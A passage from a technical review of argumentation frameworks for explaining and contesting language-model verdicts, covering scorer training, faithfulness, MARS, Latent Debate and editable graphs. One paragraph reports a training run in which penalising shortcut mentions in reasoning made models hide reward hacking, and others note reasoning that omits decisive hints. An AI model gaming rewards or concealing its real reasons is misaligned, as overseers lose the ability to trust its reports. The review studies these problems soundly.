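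Suppose a true claim has two supporters with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and one attacker with 0.7. The combined support is 0.8, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.55. The verdict is wrongly "uncertain", and the loss is (1 − 0.55)² ≈ 0.20. The table shows how strongly each score affects the claim, and what one small correction would do if it could change the scores directly.

| Argument | Score | Change in claim's strength per unit of score | Corrected score |
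|---|---|---|---|
| First supporter | 0.60 | +0.25 | 0.645 |
| Second supporter | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.536 |
| Attacker | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.610 |

The claim's strength rises to about 0.61 and the loss falls to 0.15. The correction changes the numbers inside the scorer, so it also affects other arguments.

Reinforcement learning trains the writer by making outputs with higher rewards more likely. A set of arguments gets a reward of 100 if it leads to the correct verdict. Otherwise, the reward falls steadily as the claim's strength gets further from the correct range, down to −100 at the greatest possible distance. The strength of 0.55 in the example gives a reward of 200 × 0.55 / (2/3) − 100 = 65. The reward would be 35 if the claim were false and 100 if the correct label were "uncertain".

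Freedman and colleagues sampled two sets of arguments for each claim. If the second set gave the claim a strength of 0.70, it would receive a reward of 100, and training would favour it over the first. If both sets receive 100, the model writing the arguments learns nothing from them, because the method compares rewards only within each pair. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the arguments are accurate or fair, so the model could receive 100 on a true claim by leaving out the best objections.

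### Accuracy after training

The training set had 1,000 claims, about a third with each label. The test claims were the 750-claim set and the 1,746 AVeriTeC claims on which untrained graphs had done worse than direct answers. The table shows accuracy for the 750-claim set and balanced accuracy for AVeriTeC, in per cent. Except where the writer was trained, all graphs use the same arguments from untrained Qwen3-8B, so differences between scorers come only from the scores.

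| Method | First set | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5 | 45.4 |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled claims | 65.9 | 44.6 |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning | 59.2 | 48.5 |
| Untrained writer and scorer | 58.5 | 40.6 |
| Trained writer, untrained scorer | 59.1 | 42.6 |
| Untrained writer, scorer trained on Qwen's arguments | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Untrained writer, scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments | 67.7 | 46.0 |
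| Trained writer, scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments | 66.8 | 45.8 |

Training the scorer on GPT-5's arguments raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the first set and 5.4 on AVeriTeC. The 95% confidence intervals for the trained and untrained scorers do not overlap on either set, though they nearly touch on AVeriTeC. This scorer also did best on separate validation claims, so its lead is not just the result of selecting the best scorer on the test sets. Nearly all the gain came from the second phase of training. After the first phase alone, the scorer reached only 58.8% on the first set and 41.0% on AVeriTeC.

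The comparison with trained direct models is closer. The scorer beat the better direct model by 1.8 points on the first set, or about 14 claims. It trailed the better one by 2.5 points on AVeriTeC, but that model did much worse on the first set.

Training the writer raised accuracy by 0.6 and 2.0 points on the two sets when the scorer was untrained. With the best scorer, it lowered accuracy slightly on both sets. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the scorer, which they had trained first and then kept fixed, was not suited to the trained writer's arguments. Training the writer took 11 to 19 hours on three powerful processors, whereas the main phase of scorer training took 10 to 20 minutes.

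Some of the gain from training may come from the scorer adapting to the thresholds. If two attackers each score 0.5 or more, their combined attack is at least 0.75, and the claim cannot count as true however highly its supporters score. Likewise, two such supporters prevent a claim from counting as false. An untrained scorer that gives decent scores to both sides will often return "uncertain". Freedman and colleagues tried tuning the thresholds for trained scorers, but the best one's results barely changed, at 67.8% and 46.1%. They did not tune them for the untrained scorer, so it is unclear how much better thresholds would reduce its deficit.

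They also retrained the writer with a narrower "uncertain" range, from 0.4 to 0.6. One combination of writer and scorer then rose from 46.8% to 48.5% on AVeriTeC, matching the best direct model, but fell from 58.1% to 53.8% on the first set. The other combination gained half a point on the first set and lost about two points on AVeriTeC.

The results were weaker with a second model, Gemma-4-E4B. Its direct answers were 52.4% accurate on the first set and 44.4% on AVeriTeC. The best untrained graphs reached 49.2% and 37.0%, and the best trained scorer reached 51.7% and 40.4%. Training therefore recovered most of the loss on the first set but less than half of it on AVeriTeC. The best Gemma scorer was trained on Gemma's own arguments. Training on GPT-5's arguments helped much less than it had with Qwen.

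In other settings, training through an argumentation formula need not reduce accuracy much. *Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) trained classifiers for images and tabular data in which the arguments are labelled examples. Each example can support others with the same label and attack those with a different one, and a variant of MLP-based semantics calculates the result. On nine datasets, the macro F1 was higher than an ordinary neural network's on four, at most 1.3 points lower on another four, and 6.5 points lower on a chess dataset. An earlier version, described in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould and Toni, 2025), timed out on five of the six tabular datasets in the same tests. In both versions the arguments already exist, so accuracy does not depend on how well a language model writes arguments.

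### Could the wording give the label away?

The first test set has a flaw that could inflate the gains from training. Its true and false claims come from StrategyClaim, but its uncertain claims come from a collection of 710 controversial debate topics that Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) assembled for *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* One of these claims is that using robotics in manufacturing leads to better product quality. A model could learn to recognise the style of the debate topics and answer "uncertain" without weighing any arguments. A program that recognised every debate topic and guessed at random on the other claims would be right about 66.7% of the time, one percentage point less than the best scorer.

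The training data are split in a similar way. The true and false claims come from TruthfulClaim, and the uncertain ones come from Freedman and Toni's *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025). They asked GPT-4o to write claims with a 10% to 90% chance of being true. A scorer could therefore learn to link style with label in training, but this would help on the test only if GPT-4o's claims resemble the debate topics.

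These training labels are also rough. A claim that GPT-4o wrote to be 90% likely would still have a target strength of 0.5. The probabilities themselves are doubtful. GPT-4o's estimates for a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, but the sum was off by more than 10 points in 59% of the pairs Freedman and Toni tested.

AVeriTeC is the cleaner test because the claims under all three labels come from the same real-world collection. Its "uncertain" label means that fact-checkers found conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The best evidence that training helps is therefore the 5.4-point gain on AVeriTeC, although balanced accuracy there is still 46.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On the first set, a simple classifier given only the wording of each claim would show how well style alone predicts the label.

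### Better verdicts from worse scores

Freedman and colleagues also gave the trained scorers the ranking test on which untrained Qwen3-8B had done well. They used only GPT-5's argument sets that Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice ranked in the same order as GPT-5. The table shows each scorer's rank correlation with this order and its accuracy in per cent. "Verdict loss" is the training described above, and "added losses" are explained below.

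| Scorer | Ranking | First set | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.878 | 58.5 | 40.6 |
| Qwen's arguments, verdict loss | 0.525 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen's arguments, added losses | 0.944 | 59.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5's arguments, verdict loss | 0.709 | 67.7 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5's arguments, added losses | 0.921 | 58.4 | 46.6 |

Training on verdicts alone made both scorers worse at ranking. In the worked example, swapping the two supporters' scores leaves the claim's strength at exactly 0.55, so the verdict loss provides no information about which supporter is better. The loss also pushes every argument on the losing side towards 0, including the good ones.

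*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of problem a reasoning shortcut. In its example, a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A model trained only on when to stop may mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop every time. The error becomes dangerous under a new rule that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are present. Measuring accuracy on the original task cannot reveal the mistake. The usual remedy is to supervise the intermediate values directly, which here means training the model on labels for pedestrians and red lights.

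The added ranking loss penalises the scorer unless each argument scores at least 0.1 more than the next weaker one, and the added consistency loss penalises different scores for paraphrases of the same argument. Together they restored the ranking, but the GPT-5 scorer's accuracy on the first set fell from 67.7% to 58.4%, about the same as before training.

DF-QuAD may make this conflict worse. Suppose a true claim has four attackers that differ in quality. The ranking loss requires gaps of at least 0.1 between their scores, so the lowest scores they can have are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which give a combined attack of about 0.50. DF-QuAD caps the combined support at 1, so the claim cannot rise above 0.75 even if its supporters score 1. Under quadratic energy, four supporters at 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would raise the same claim to 0.94.

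When Freedman and colleagues retrained the scorers with quadratic energy, the conflict on the first set almost disappeared. The GPT-5 scorer was 68.1% accurate with the verdict loss alone and 68.0% with the added losses. On AVeriTeC, the added losses raised its accuracy from 44.5% to 45.8%. With the same losses, the scorer trained on Qwen's arguments gained 4.3 points on the first set but lost 1.9 on AVeriTeC. Neither formula was consistently better. The published ranking results cover only the scorers trained with DF-QuAD.

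The conflict is also absent under DF-QuAD on AVeriTeC, the cleaner test. There, the added losses raised the accuracy of both scorers, and the trained scorers with better rankings were also more accurate. The large drop therefore occurred with one scorer and one formula, on the test set where style may reveal the label. The added losses might have stopped that scorer from relying on style, but this would not explain why the quadratic energy version kept its high accuracy.

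The ranking correlation of 0.921 may partly reflect GPT-5's preferences, because GPT-5 wrote the rankings for both training and testing, and no people judged the arguments. The variance between paraphrases also fell, from 0.013 to between 0.005 and 0.008 in all four trained scorers. Low variance alone does not show that scores are accurate, because a scorer that gave every argument the same number would have a variance of zero.

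Work on chain-of-thought suggests that training can improve a model's written reasoning without reducing its accuracy. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model only for correct answers on 40 tasks. On 19 of them, the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning, and on 17 it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning. The researchers then added rewards for reasoning that influenced the answer and let another model work it out. This improved the reasoning and maintained accuracy.

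A trained scorer could also reach the right verdict by judging the claim directly, since it sees the claim beside each argument. If it predicts that the claim is true, it can score all the supporters high and all the attackers low. Researchers call this leakage, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines as an intermediate value carrying more information about the final label than the concept it stands for does. The same paper notes that confining a model to its stated concepts can substantially reduce accuracy, so removing leakage from the scores might undo some of the gain from training.

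*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes how to detect leakage by checking how well a model can still predict the label from concepts that should be irrelevant to it. Similarly, a researcher could test argument scores by replacing each claim's arguments with ones about an unrelated subject. If the graph still returned the correct verdict more often than chance, the scores would have to reflect the scorer's own opinion of the claim.

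## What exactly does the explanation explain?

If a language model judges the claim directly and then picks argument scores to match, the resulting graph is misleading because it still looks like a weighing of arguments. The graph does show exactly how the verdict followed from the scores, which is faithfulness of the computation. An argumentation framework guarantees this, but it does not guarantee faithfulness to the model, which would require showing why the model gave those scores.

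### One graph, two histories

Freedman and colleagues call their verdicts faithful "by construction" because anyone can recalculate them from the displayed scores. There is no such assurance when a model generates its justification after its answer, because the answer would have been the same whatever justification followed.

Suppose a system assesses the claim "this paper should be accepted" from a neutral starting score of 0.5. The supporting argument, that the experiments cover twelve datasets, has a base score of 0.8. The attacking argument, that the experiments leave out the two strongest competing methods, has a base score of 0.6. DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the verdict is "accept".

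These scores could come from sound judgment. The missing comparisons may be a real flaw that the researchers can easily repair, which would justify 0.6. But suppose the scorer's prompt also included the title page, which names a famous laboratory, and the scorer would have given the same objection 0.9 had the laboratory been unknown. With a score of 0.9, the claim's strength would have been 0.45 and the verdict "reject". The laboratory's name would then have decided the outcome, even though the graph is the same one that sound judgment would produce and every step of the calculation is correct.

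Bias can also enter before the scoring. If the model never writes the objection, the claim reaches 0.9 and the reader sees no sign that anything is missing. An estimated starting score, which largely determined the results in the ArgLLM tests, can also introduce bias.

### What reasoning text leaves out

Chain-of-thought also gives reasons, but they may not include the ones that influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using prompts in which the correct option in every solved example was "A". The models then tended to choose A, but their written reasoning gave other grounds.

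In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

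Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, that penalized shortcuts, meaning ways to earn the training reward without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

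The same thing could happen to an argumentation graph. If developers penalised arguments that mention a laboratory's reputation, the arguments would stop mentioning it, but reputation could still influence the scores.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) explain how reasoning text can improve an answer without describing how the model reached it. They compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. The notes only have to be useful to the person writing them, who may leave out most of the working or use a private code. In their example, a program calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but adds 10 to every number it writes down. The program works just as well, but anyone who reads its notes literally will misunderstand them.

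In an ArgLLM, DF-QuAD calculates the verdict by taking each score at its numerical value, so a hidden meaning in the scores can't affect that calculation. It could still affect how the scores are assigned, since the scorer could give an argument 0.8 because the claim seems true rather than because the argument is good.

### The case for self-explanations

An explanation can be informative even if it leaves things out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its next answer. In one task, a model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease and explains its judgment. A second model sees this answer and the description of a similar patient, then predicts the first model's answer for that patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If age decided the first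 answer and the explanation says so, the explanation should help the second model when the similar patient is older.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. The two cases in a pair came from real data where possible and differed in at most two features. Five predictor models made the predictions. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

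- gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A predictor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 79% has a gain of 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The average gain was largest for predicting diabetes (42.8%) and smallest for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit (6.0%).

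For the ten models with published figures, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

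Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. In all five families, the gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the model's own explanation. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations from other models still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply.

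Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, predicting the model's most likely answer in each case would have given a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations.

These results are consistent with the hint experiments, because an explanation can be useful on average and still omit the decisive factor in a particular case. Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because newer models are less easily swayed by hints. They also note that their test covers average cases in which models had no clear incentive to mislead, so it may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

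Their test also measures whether an explanation helps predict the model's output in other cases, which faithfulness by construction does not guarantee. An ArgLLM's graph for one patient fully explains how the scores led to the verdict. But for the next patient, the model writes new arguments and gives them new scores, and the old graph may be of little help in predicting them. Giving predictors ArgLLM graphs instead of ordinary explanations would show which reveals more about the model.

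### An exact record of a variable judgment

A malware detector illustrates what a fixed rule can and cannot guarantee. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) compares two ways of using a language model to judge whether a Windows or Linux program is malicious. Both use the same evidence from the file, such as commands, web addresses and system functions. In the direct method, the model labels the file benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown. In the claim method, the model lists claims about the file, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and a fixed rule converts the claims into a label.

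The rule is simpler than a gradual semantics. It multiplies each category's weight by a factor for severity and adds up the results. Suppose the model makes three claims:

- suspicious use of system functions, severity 4: 2.2 × 1.25 = 2.75
- a network address, severity 3: 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0
- a trusted signature, severity 3: −1.5 × 1.0 = −1.5

The total is 2.25. Choi tuned the threshold for "suspicious" separately for each model, from 1.75 for Qwen3.5-397B to 6.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same three claims would therefore make a file suspicious if they came from Qwen and benign if they came from Gemini, so a severity of 4 can only be interpreted relative to the model that assigned it.

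On 1,195 files, direct labels were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. An older model that the provider has since withdrawn was 16.3 points more accurate with claims. The claim method keeps a record that anyone can use to recalculate the labels. Choi reran the rule on 9,456 stored sets of claims and reproduced every label, including 2,366 from two models that are no longer available. Choi could also apply a different rule to the old claims without calling a model again. The two rules agreed on only 49.5% of the labels, so the results depend heavily on the choice of formula.

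Choi writes that the link between claims and verdict "does not establish semantic correctness or reveal the model's internal reasoning". The link guarantees the same result only if the claims stay the same, and they often do not. Choi ran both methods ten times on 59 files with three models, which gives 177 combinations of file and model. The direct method made the same decision about whether to raise an alert in all ten runs for 157 combinations (89%), and the claim method did so for 137 (77%). Putting a deterministic rule after the model therefore did not make the whole system more stable.

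The claims also held little more information than ordinary explanations. Choi trained a simple classifier to identify a file's malware family from the stored text. Using the claims instead of the same model's free-text justification changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +4.6 points. However, the rule uses the claims, but not the justification, to calculate a label. No expert checked whether the claims were correct or whether they helped analysts.

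### Building the graph from inside the model

ArgLLMs and MARS take the model's output as given and make the next step transparent. In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) instead try to represent what happens inside the model before it answers "true" or "false". Their arguments are hidden states rather than sentences. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model calculates for a word, or part of a word, at one of its layers.

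Latent Debate builds its graph in four steps:

1. It takes the hidden states for the last five or six words of the prompt at every layer except the final one.
2. It applies the model's own output step to each hidden state early, to see whether that state leans towards "true" or "false". The lean, weighted by the importance of the word, becomes a base score between −1 and 1.
3. It connects the states from left to right within each layer, then connects the last states of the layers from bottom to top. Two connected states support each other's lean if their signs match, and otherwise the earlier one attacks the later one.
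4. A new gradual semantics calculates the strengths, and the sign of the top right state gives the verdict.

With E as the sum of the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters, the semantics is:

- σ(x) = tanh(E) + τ(x) · (1 − tanh(|E|))

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The paper illustrates the formula with arguments about whether to play football. The proposal to play has a base score of 0.5, and the objection that it may rain has a base score of −0.5. A forecast of no rain, with a score of 0.1, attacks the objection and weakens it to −0.35. Another argument, that playing will be fun, has a score of 0.6. For the proposal, E = −0.35 + 0.6 = 0.25, so its strength rises from 0.5 to 0.62.

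The table shows how often each method gave the same answer as the model, in per cent, averaged over six datasets of 500 claims each.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state chosen at random | 70.5 | 70.8 | 67.8 |
| Majority vote of the hidden states | 80.0 | 92.3 | 87.9 |
| Latent Debate | 83.6 | 92.4 | 96.6 |
| Top right hidden state alone | 87.0 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

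The graph reproduces most answers, but on two of the three models a single hidden state, the top right one, does so more often. This is not surprising, because that state comes from the last word at the last layer before the output, where the model has almost finished its calculation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is not significantly more faithful than simpler methods, but they prefer it because it also represents the model's internal structure.

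Their tests with other connections cast some doubt on that reason. In a language model, each word can draw on all the words before it, and its hidden state carries forward from layer to layer. The version of the graph closest to this structure matched the model's answers only 47.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the simple version. The simple graph therefore fits the answers well without following the paths information takes through the model.

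Latent Debate seems more useful for spotting errors. A classifier that used features of the graph, such as the amount of disagreement in each group of layers, separated wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An existing method that reads hidden states directly did equally well on average, but the graph has the advantage of showing where the warning comes from. Disagreement in the middle layers was the strongest sign of a wrong answer. In a separate comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, the top right state alone scored 0.58 and the graph 0.79, so the method that best matches a model's answers is not necessarily the most informative about them.

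### What each approach makes transparent

The table applies the four meanings of transparency from the first section to these approaches.

| Approach | Are there readable reasons? | Can a reader recalculate the verdict? | Is the origin of the inputs clear? | Does an edit change the verdict predictably? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text or self-explanation | Yes, but they may omit what mattered | No | Usually not | No |
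| ArgLLM | Yes | Yes, from the scores | No | Yes, within the graph |
| MARS | Yes, as short claims | Yes, from categories and severities | Partly, because the system stores the evidence | Yes, for claims, weights and thresholds |
| Latent Debate | No, only leanings towards true or false | Only the graph's verdict, which may differ from the model's | Yes, down to the word and layer | No, because the model ignores the graph |

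None of the four shows why a model gave a particular score. Even Latent Debate, which locates each number exactly, cannot identify the fact or association that made a hidden state lean towards "true".

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reasoned. In medicine, for example, the model would present evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. An ArgLLM's arguments suit this use well, since a doctor can check whether an argument is sound without knowing why the model wrote it. Its scores are harder to use this way, because a number such as 0.6 doesn't include any reasoning the doctor could check.

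### How to test the scores

Researchers can still learn something about the scores by varying the conditions and seeing how the scores change. The simplest test is to repeat the scoring. A system could score each argument ten times, then report the spread and the share of runs that produce the same verdict. In the paper example, the two arguments are 0.2 apart. If each score varied independently with a typical deviation of 0.11, the figure for untrained Qwen3-8B when GPT-5 reworded its arguments, the verdict would reverse in about one run in ten. Researchers also need to repeat the whole process, including writing the arguments, because Choi's results show that a model's claims can change between runs even when the evidence is identical.

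Paraphrasing an argument tests whether its score depends on meaning or on style. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even removing a comma can change a model's answer. A tester could rewrite each argument in several ways, some longer or more confident, and have a person confirm that the meaning is the same. The trained scorers in the previous section gave more consistent scores across paraphrases than the untrained one.

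Reversing the claim tests whether the scorer gives higher scores to arguments that support whichever claim it is given. The tester replaces "this paper should be accepted" with "this paper should be rejected", so the supporting argument becomes the attacking one and vice versa. The arguments have not changed, so their scores should stay at 0.8 and 0.6, and the new claim should have a strength of 0.4. If the scorer gives 0.8 to the supporting argument and 0.6 to the attacking one both times, each claim has a strength of 0.6, and the system recommends both accepting and rejecting the paper.

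A scorer could pass all three tests and still favour famous laboratories. Detecting this bias requires changing a detail that should not affect the score. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) designed such a test for language models that judge two summaries of a document against each other. They keep the summaries fixed and vary the labels that state whether a language model or an older program wrote each one. The labels can be absent, correct, swapped or replaced with an impressive but meaningless badge. In one version, the judge sees swapped labels first and then the correct ones. In their study, labels and badges substantially influenced the judges' decisions or explanations.

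As a remedy, they also had the judges write notes on each summary, with supporting quotations, and then base their scores on those notes without editing them. This made the judges much less sensitive to the labels. An argument scorer could similarly record what is right and wrong with an argument before giving it a number. Readers could then check the notes behind each score, although the scorer could still give a score that doesn't follow from them.

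For the paper example, the tester would score the same objection with the famous laboratory's real name, with another name and with no name. If the objection gets 0.6 with the real name and 0.9 in the other two versions, the test has revealed a bias that the original graph did not show. The test only works for details that someone thinks to change, so a developer would have to decide in advance which details should not affect the score.

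## Can a person correct the decision, and does the correction carry over?

A tester who finds that a famous laboratory's name influenced an objection's score can correct the score and recalculate the verdict. When a language model answers directly, there is no score to correct, so the tester can only tell the model about the mistake and ask again. Freedman and colleagues point out that this may not have the intended effect, because the model's output is partly random.

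### Two guarantees about direction

Freedman and colleagues define two contestability properties for graphs like those of ArgLLMs, which are trees with the claim at the root. They first count the attacks along the path from each argument to the claim. An argument is pro if this number is even (including zero) and con if it is odd. An argument that supports the claim is therefore pro, and so is one that attacks an attacker of the claim.

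Let α* be the claim, Q the original graph and Q′ the edited one. The properties are:

- **Base score contestability.** Suppose τ′(β) > τ(β) for one argument β and nothing else changes. Then σ_Q′(α*) ≥ σ_Q(α*) if β is pro, and σ_Q′(α*) ≤ σ_Q(α*) if β is con.
- **Argument relation contestability.** Suppose Q′ is Q with a new argument β and one edge from β to an existing argument. The same two inequalities hold.

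Strengthening or adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and strengthening or adding a con argument never raises it. Weakening or removing an argument has the opposite effect. Freedman and colleagues proved that DF-QuAD has both properties.

Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has a supporting argument scored 0.6 and an attacking argument scored 0.9. Its strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, so the verdict is "false". A user notices a fallacy in the attacking argument and lowers its score to 0.5. The claim's strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the verdict changes to "true". Freedman and colleagues give an example with the same reduction for a claim that an ArgLLM had wrongly judged false.

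The user could instead add an argument that explains the fallacy. If this new argument has a score of 0.5 and attacks the argument against the claim, that argument's strength falls to 0.45 and the claim's rises to 0.575. The verdict is again "true", but now the graph contains the reason for the correction.

An edit can also have no effect, because the inequalities allow the strength to stay the same. If the claim had a second attacker at full strength, the combined attack would be 1 whatever the first attacker's score, and the claim's strength would stay at 0.3. Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of both properties, and under it the edit would raise the claim's strength from 0.19 to 0.28, which is still "false".

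The model's confidence in its starting score can also prevent a reversal. If the model had given the claim a starting score of 0.2, the same edit under DF-QuAD would raise the claim's strength only from 0.14 to 0.28.

Both properties concern the direction of the change, not whether the new verdict is true. If a user misread a sound attacking argument and lowered its score, the verdict would change just as reliably as if the user had corrected a real error. Someone with an interest in the outcome could also lower the score deliberately, so a system that accepts edits should record who made each one and why.

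Like monotonicity, both guarantees hold only when a single path connects the edited argument to the claim. They don't extend to ArgRAG, because its passages can support or attack one another, so one passage can affect the claim through several paths.

### Tools for making corrections

Dejl and colleagues built ArgLLM-App to let users edit the arguments behind a claim. One example is the claim that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. Users can change the base score of each piece of evidence with a slider and add a supporter or an attacker with buttons. They can also upload PDFs for the model to use when it writes arguments, or type information into a chat for the system to turn into arguments.

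The chat is easier to use than the graph, but it makes the correction depend on the language model, which selects the argument that the new information concerns and classifies the information as supporting or attacking it. The guarantee applies only once the new argument is in the graph, so a user who types an objection still needs to check that the model placed it correctly.

Finding the mistake may be harder than correcting it. ArgLLM-App allows two layers of arguments, with up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument, so a user may face up to 72 arguments. Dejl and colleagues set the two-layer limit to avoid overloading users. The contribution measures described earlier could help by showing users which arguments have the most influence.

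In *Glassbox* (2026), the language model can reject a user's correction. Users can change the confidence in an argument, add an argument or remove one, and they can undo these changes until they submit them. The model then receives the edits and the recalculated values, with an instruction to adopt the edits or justify keeping its original graph. This may stop some bad edits, but the model can also reject good ones, so users lose the guarantee that a correction will take effect.

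All these tools start from an existing graph. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) assumes that the arguments, relations and scores are correct, but acknowledges that extracting them reliably is still a core bottleneck. A user can correct a score by moving a slider, but may have to rebuild the graph if it misses the main issue.

### What is the smallest change that would reverse a verdict?

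A user who disagrees with a verdict may want to know how much would have to change to reverse it. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, treat this as a search problem in which the user chooses which base scores may change and how the final strengths of certain arguments should rank. For example, a user who wants a "true" verdict could add an unconnected argument fixed at 0.5 and require the claim to rank above it. The optimal solution changes the base scores by the smallest total amount, adding the sizes of all increases and decreases together.

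In the example with the supporter at 0.6 and the attacker at 0.9, the user could lower the attacker by just over 0.3, raise the supporter by the same amount, or split the change between them. If the claim's starting score can also change, raising it from 0.5 to just above 0.714 is enough. This change is smaller, about 0.21, but less informative, because the user is only declaring the claim more likely. Keeping the starting score at 0.5 means the user has to make the correction through the arguments.

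Sometimes no change to the editable base scores produces the desired ranking, for example if none of the editable arguments has a path to the arguments whose ranking should change. Kampik and colleagues tested a search program that repeatedly adjusts the scores to reduce errors in the ranking. On random layered graphs, it almost always succeeded when every base score could change, but not when only some could. The program stops when it finds a valid ranking and does not minimise the changes, so it may alter the scores more than necessary.

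Yin and colleagues studied the related problem of how to change the edge weights to give a claim a chosen strength. They showed how to calculate the lowest and highest strengths that the weights can produce, and that every value in between is possible. Their program adjusts the weights in steps, based on how strongly each one affects the claim. They did not look for the smallest change either. In tests on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, the target was always the midpoint of the possible range, so a solution existed each time. The program reached the target on every graph, in under 1.5 seconds on average.

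A user may want a strength that no choice of weights can produce. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a film has a strength of 0.827 under MLP-based semantics and the user wants 0.3. The only attack on the film comes from its writing, which has a strength of 0.02. Even with that attack at full weight and both supports at zero, the film's strength stays above 0.77, so the user would have to contest the film's base score.

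### One general graph for each treatment

Each of these corrections applies to a single graph. Dejl, Williams and Toni designed ArgEval, the system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, to make corrections last by reusing one general graph per treatment. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads clinical guidelines and lists the treatments they mention.
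2. For each treatment, the model writes arguments for and against, gives them base scores and states when each argument applies.
3. For each new patient, the model extracts the relevant facts from a written description.
4. A program removes the arguments that don't apply, along with any replies to them. DF-QuAD then calculates the strength of each treatment.

For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves "eloquent" parts of the brain, which control functions such as speech and movement. It also applies if the patient's Karnofsky score, a rating from 0 to 100 of how well someone manages everyday activities, is below 50. The program keeps this argument for a patient with a score of 30 and removes it for a patient with a score of 90 whose tumour doesn't involve eloquent areas.

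The researchers tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, using four clinical guidelines. The model found 179 treatments, which the researchers narrowed to nine common ones. They created 360 imaginary patients by combining four ages, three results of a genetic marker test, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. They used a set of rules that an oncologist reviewed and helped to develop to label each treatment for each patient as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", which gave 3,240 labels.

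In the direct method, a language model read the patient's description and the relevant guideline passages, reasoned about them and scored the treatment from 0 to 1. An adapted ArgLLM built a new graph for every combination of patient and treatment. The table shows the percentage of scores that matched the labels and how many tokens (words or parts of words), in millions, the models read and wrote. Ranges cover different versions of a method, and the token figures cover both models.

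| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.75 | 86.30 | 17.0–17.8 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Adapted ArgLLM | 84.29–86.76 | 82.16–86.17 | 78–96 | 20–26 |
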